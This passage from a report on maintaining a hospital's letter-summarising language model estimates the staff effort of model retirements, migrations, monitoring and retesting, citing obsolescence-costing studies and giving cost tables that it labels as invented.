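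The hospital can wrap a model in the same way, but the wrapper protects against changes in the model's interface more than changes in its behaviour. Unlike two databases, which should return the same record for the same query, two models may summarise the same letter differently. The wrapper would save programming time, but the hospital would still have to do most of the retesting.

Reifer, Basili and colleagues (2003) call their findings in *Eight lessons learned during COTS-based systems maintenance* only a first step towards the evidence that buyers need. These early studies support including both impact analysis and the number of products in a cost estimate, but they give no figures for language models.

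### Forecasting when a model will retire

Engineers who maintain aircraft have a similar problem with electronic parts, which manufacturers may stop making decades before the aircraft leaves service. Peter Sandborn, an engineer at the University of Maryland, has worked on forecasting when manufacturers will discontinue parts, for example from how long they sold earlier ones. The aircraft's owner can then buy a lifetime's supply, find a substitute or redesign the equipment. An API customer cannot stockpile calls to a model, so it usually has to find a substitute.

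*Estimating for Life* (Eilingsfeld, Biehn and Schindler, 2024) describes how the German armed forces budget for obsolete parts. It calls obsolescence a "known unknown", a cost that planners can expect without knowing when it will come or how large it will be. Older cost models assumed that spare parts would never change. The paper also treats the cost of investigating equipment that turns out to have no fault as a known unknown. The hospital's equivalent is the cost of investigating a false alarm from its monitoring.

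Leaving out such costs can make a budget far too small. Eilingsfeld and colleagues cite an example from military aircraft, where higher failure rates early and late in an aircraft's life add 70% to maintenance costs. A budget that omitted this increase would be 41% below the actual cost.

The hospital can estimate a language model's lifetime from developers' retirement tables. Anthropic's table gives retirement dates for 12 snapshots whose identifiers contain a date. The time from the date in the identifier to retirement ranges from 12 to 25 months, with a median of about 14.

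Model lifetimes vary more at OpenAI. Its published shutdown dates give the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 a lifetime of 40 months, the May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o 29 months, and o4-mini 18 months. Some specialised variants last less than ten months.

These figures do not prove that lifetimes are getting shorter. Models still running have no final lifetime yet, so the recent models in such a table are mostly the ones that retired early. The date in an identifier can also be a few weeks before the public release.

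The hospital gets less than the full lifetime of a model because it has to test the model before using it. If a model lasts 14 months and the hospital adopts it three months after release, it gets 11 months of use and migrates about once a year. If it adopts the model eight months after release, it gets six months and migrates twice a year. Choosing a long-established model can therefore double the number of migrations, even though it may seem more cautious.

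The interface can change too. Anthropic's API version 2026-10-21 removes the temperature setting for every model. A hospital that moved to this version would have to change its software and repeat some tests, even if it kept the same model snapshot.

### An estimate that counts events

Because the work comes from events outside the hospital's control, the estimate can count those events:

Yearly cost = standing monitoring + the sum over event types of (events per year × effort per event)

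The effort for an event covers diagnosis, impact analysis, retesting, changes to prompts and guards, and approval. The following figures are invented.

| Item | Events per year | Person-days per event | Person-days per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing monitoring | – | – | 30 |
| Migration to a new model | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Real change in the service | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| False alarm | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | | | 128 |

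Maintenance work totals a little over half of a full-time post. Monitoring takes about an hour each working day. A daily test with a 1% false-alarm rate would produce roughly four false alarms a year.

The assumption of three real changes is harder to justify. Chauvin and colleagues found lower rates, but their methods would miss some changes to filters. Ten days per change is also optimistic in some cases. Reading the 2,995 letters needed to support the hospital's main target takes 12.5 days by itself, so the estimate assumes that impact analysis usually shows that a smaller test is enough.

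Migrations account for most of the uncertainty. With two a year, the total rises to 188 person-days. If each migration takes 40 to 90 person-days and the hospital has one or two a year, the total could be anywhere from 108 to 248. The hospital would therefore learn more from carefully recording the person-days spent on its next migration than from refining its estimate for false alarms.

Most of this cost does not depend on how many letters the hospital receives. The model writes 1,400 summaries a week that would otherwise take staff four minutes each, which saves about 607 person-days a year before corrections. A hospital whose model wrote only 295 a week would save 128 days, all of which would go to maintenance. If that hospital received about 420 letters a week, it would also need more than four months to collect the 7,752 letters for the test, which is longer than many notice periods.

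### Reducing the cost of each migration

The hospital can reduce the effort of a migration by designing its system and safety case so that a new model affects fewer parts. Suppose this modular design cuts a migration from 60 days to 35.

| Step | Original safety case | Modular safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 1 | 1 |
| Impact analysis | 4 | 1 |
| Retesting | 44 | 26 |
| Changes to prompts and guards | 6 | 4 |
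| Approval | 5 | 3 |
| Total person-days | 60 | 35 |

With one migration a year, the yearly total falls from 128 to 103 days. If the redesign took 50 days, it would save that much time after two migrations.

A register that links each claim to its evidence can shorten the impact analysis, but most of the time saved has to come from shorter retesting. The 26 days would cover one week of running both models side by side, followed by a test of 4,742 letters with at most one uncorrected omission. For an 80% chance of passing, the system could let through only about one omission every three weeks. The hospital would therefore have to improve its patient records or its allergy check before it could save this time.

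It also helps if a new model does not force changes elsewhere. The USC Center for Software Engineering gives a formula for the number of connections that engineers must check when they change k of a system's m parts, if every part connects to every other:

Connections to check = k × (m − k) + k × (k − 1) ÷ 2

The hospital's system has seven parts: the scanner, the patient-matching software, the prompt, the model, the allergy check, the correcting staff and the clinician's screen. If only the model changes, the hospital checks 6 of the 21 possible connections. If the prompt and the allergy check must change too, the number rises to 15. Not every part of the real system connects to every other, so these numbers are upper limits.

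### The separate cost of a sudden withdrawal

A sudden withdrawal is too rare and too disruptive to include in the yearly table. If the hospital lost its model permanently and needed 90 days to qualify another, staff would spend about 1,200 extra hours, or 150 person-days, writing summaries. Migration would take another 60 person-days, for a total of 210.

The expected work per year is this figure multiplied by the yearly probability of a withdrawal. At 1% it is about 2 person-days, and at 20% it is 42. The June 2026 export order against Claude Fable 5 shows that a withdrawal can happen, but one case is weak evidence of how often. The average is also a poor guide to staffing, because the hospital will need either no extra staff or more than two full-time people immediately.

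Keeping a second model from another developer on standby would avoid most of the disruption. But if it needed one migration, three investigations of real changes and four of false alarms each year, it would take 98 person-days of work a year. Counting only staff time, this would be worthwhile only if the hospital expected a permanent withdrawal nearly every other year. Trained staff who can write summaries by hand are a cheaper reserve if the hospital can call on them in time. If it cannot, the standby model may still be worthwhile because a delayed urgent referral could harm a patient.

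### How little anyone has measured

No published study appears to report how many working days a deployer needs to move a system with a safety case from one closed model to another. Researchers have measured how outputs change between models, but those measurements don't show how long it takes to find the effects, repair the prompt and get approval. Developers' retirement tables help to estimate how often migrations happen, but not how much work each one takes.

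The closest estimate comes from Cruickshank and Kohtz (2024), in *Planning for AI Sustainment*, a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium. For each model and task, they multiply the hourly cost of a suitable worker by the hours the task takes across all the year's events, and add up the results. Their example is an image-recognition system on military vehicles.

| Task | Estimated hours per event |
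|---|---|
| Retrain the model | 32 |
| Collect and label data | 120 |
| Monitor the data | 80 |
| Monitor the model | 80 |
| Replace and certify the model | 180 |

A major training exercise in a new landscape takes more hours, 320 of them for data collection and labelling. If a brigade had one such exercise and one ordinary exercise a year, did every monitoring, labelling and retraining task once in each, and replaced the model once, it would need about 1,170 hours, or 147 eight-hour days.

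This total is close to the hospital's 128 days, but the similarity is not evidence for either figure. Cruickshank and Kohtz chose their hours to illustrate the method. They warn that the 180 hours for replacement and certification could vary wildly, because nobody has yet done all of those tasks together for such a system. The two cases also differ because the brigade's staff can retrain the model, which the hospital cannot do.

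The method is more useful in other settings than the numbers are. It separates how often a task happens from how long it takes and who does it, so the hospital could replace each guess with a measurement.

In *Maintainability Definition, Scoping, and Measurement for Machine Learning Systems*, Habibullah, Garcia Diaz and colleagues found that existing studies lacked systematic ways to measure maintenance across code, data and models. They measured how strongly files depend on one another in ten popular open-source projects. Code that calls or monitors a model tended to have more dependencies than average, which suggests that changing the model can affect other files, but they did not measure how much work this causes.

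Companies have filled similar gaps with their own records. *Costing COTS Integration* (Brooks, 2004) shows how to calibrate a cost model with data from a past project at the defence contractor Northrop Grumman. The hospital could record the hours spent on each of the five steps whenever an event occurs. After two or three migrations, its evidence would be weak but better than what it has now. Several hospitals could pool their records to learn faster.

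### Running an open-weight model instead

With an open-weight model on its own servers, the hospital could keep the same weights for as long as its chips and serving software supported them. No developer could silently change the model or force the hospital to retire it. But the hospital would have to run the servers, secure them and install patches.

The figures in this comparison are also invented, and they leave out hardware, electricity and API fees.

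| Person-days per year | Closed model through an API | Open-weight model on the hospital's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Standing monitoring | 30 | 20 |
| Migrations | 60 (one a year) | 20 (one every three years) |
| Changes in the service | 30 (three at 10 days) | 20 (four planned updates at 5 days) |
| False alarms | 8 | 4 |
| Servers, security and patching | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 128 | 164 |

On these figures, the closed model takes less work to maintain than the open-weight model with one migration a year, but more with two. The result also depends heavily on the estimate of 100 days for running the servers. If the hospital already had a team that ran similar servers and the model added only 40 days to its work, the open-weight total would fall to 104 days.

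The hospital would still have to do the work on service changes, because its own patches could also alter the outputs. It could at least choose when to install a patch, test it on a spare server and return to the old version if the patch failed, but it could not postpone an urgent security patch for long.

Open weights save less if the hospital treats them like any other purchased product. Brown describes companies that never look inside their open-source components and let outside developers decide how they change. A hospital that rented an open-weight model from a host and accepted every update would still need most of the monitoring it does now. The model also has to be good enough at the task, since being able to choose when to retire it would not make up for a much higher omission rate.

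Cruickshank and Kohtz point out that paying for each use can become very expensive at high volumes. This cost is unlikely to be decisive at 2,000 letters a week, but it could be for a national health service.

### Who pays for repeated migrations

The developer chooses when to retire a model, but each deployer pays for its own re-assurance. If 50 hospitals each spend 60 days moving from the same snapshot to the same successor, the total is 3,000 days, much of it spent on identical work. The developer saves computing capacity and bears none of this cost directly, so it may retire a model earlier than would be best overall.

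Developers can reasonably reply that if they kept every old model running, customers who migrate willingly would help pay for those who do not. They could instead sell longer access at a price that reflects its cost. For the hospital, six more months of use from each model would reduce migrations from about 1.1 to 0.7 a year and save roughly 23 person-days. It could compare that saving with the developer's price.

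Hospitals could also share the work through an outside evaluator that uses a common set of letters. If the evaluator spent 60 days on each new model, and this cut each hospital's own work to 35 days, the total for 50 hospitals would fall from 3,000 days to 1,810.

The cost also depends on how a hospital divides the work between employees and contractors. In Cruickshank and Kohtz's example, nine brigades that rely only on contractors pay about $30.2 million over 20 years, and giving most routine tasks to soldiers saves nearly $11.6 million. But the comparison uses contractors' hourly rates and soldiers' median salaries with a small addition for training, so it may understate what soldiers cost. A hospital's estimate of employee costs should include pensions, management and the clinical work its staff would otherwise do.

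Somebody has to budget for maintenance before the hospital buys the system. Eilingsfeld and colleagues note that operation and support make up the largest share of a defence system's lifetime cost, yet traditional estimating tools focus on the purchase. A hospital that paid for the summariser as a one-off project might have no money for re-assurance when the first retirement notice arrived.

### Whether AI can do the retesting

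Reading letters takes 44 of the 60 days in a migration, so it is the obvious task to automate. If a second language model graded the summaries, and staff checked only its reports and a sample of the other letters, the reading might fall from 44 days to 10. A migration would then take 26 days, and the yearly total would fall to 94 days.

The hospital would first have to show that this grader detects omissions. It should test the grader on omissions it has already found, because uncorrected omissions are so rare that a random sample of 1,000 finished summaries might contain none. If the grader detects 14 known omissions in a row, and a new model makes similar ones, the hospital can claim with 95% confidence that the grader detects at least 80% of omissions. The hospital would still need about a quarter more test letters to make up for the omissions the grader could miss.

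The grader needs maintenance too. If it is a closed model, its developer will retire it, and the hospital will have to qualify another. If this takes 15 person-days a year, the saving shrinks from 34 days to 19, and the yearly total rises to 109. Using the same model as both summariser and grader would avoid some of that work, but the model would tend to miss the same allergies in both roles.

Cruickshank and Kohtz expect generative models to change how organisations maintain AI systems, possibly by letting them adapt a model almost while it is in use, but they leave the question to future research. For a safety case, the saving depends on how much human checking the approver still requires. An approver who does not trust the grader could still ask staff to read all the letters, and the hospital would then pay for both the grader and the staff's time.
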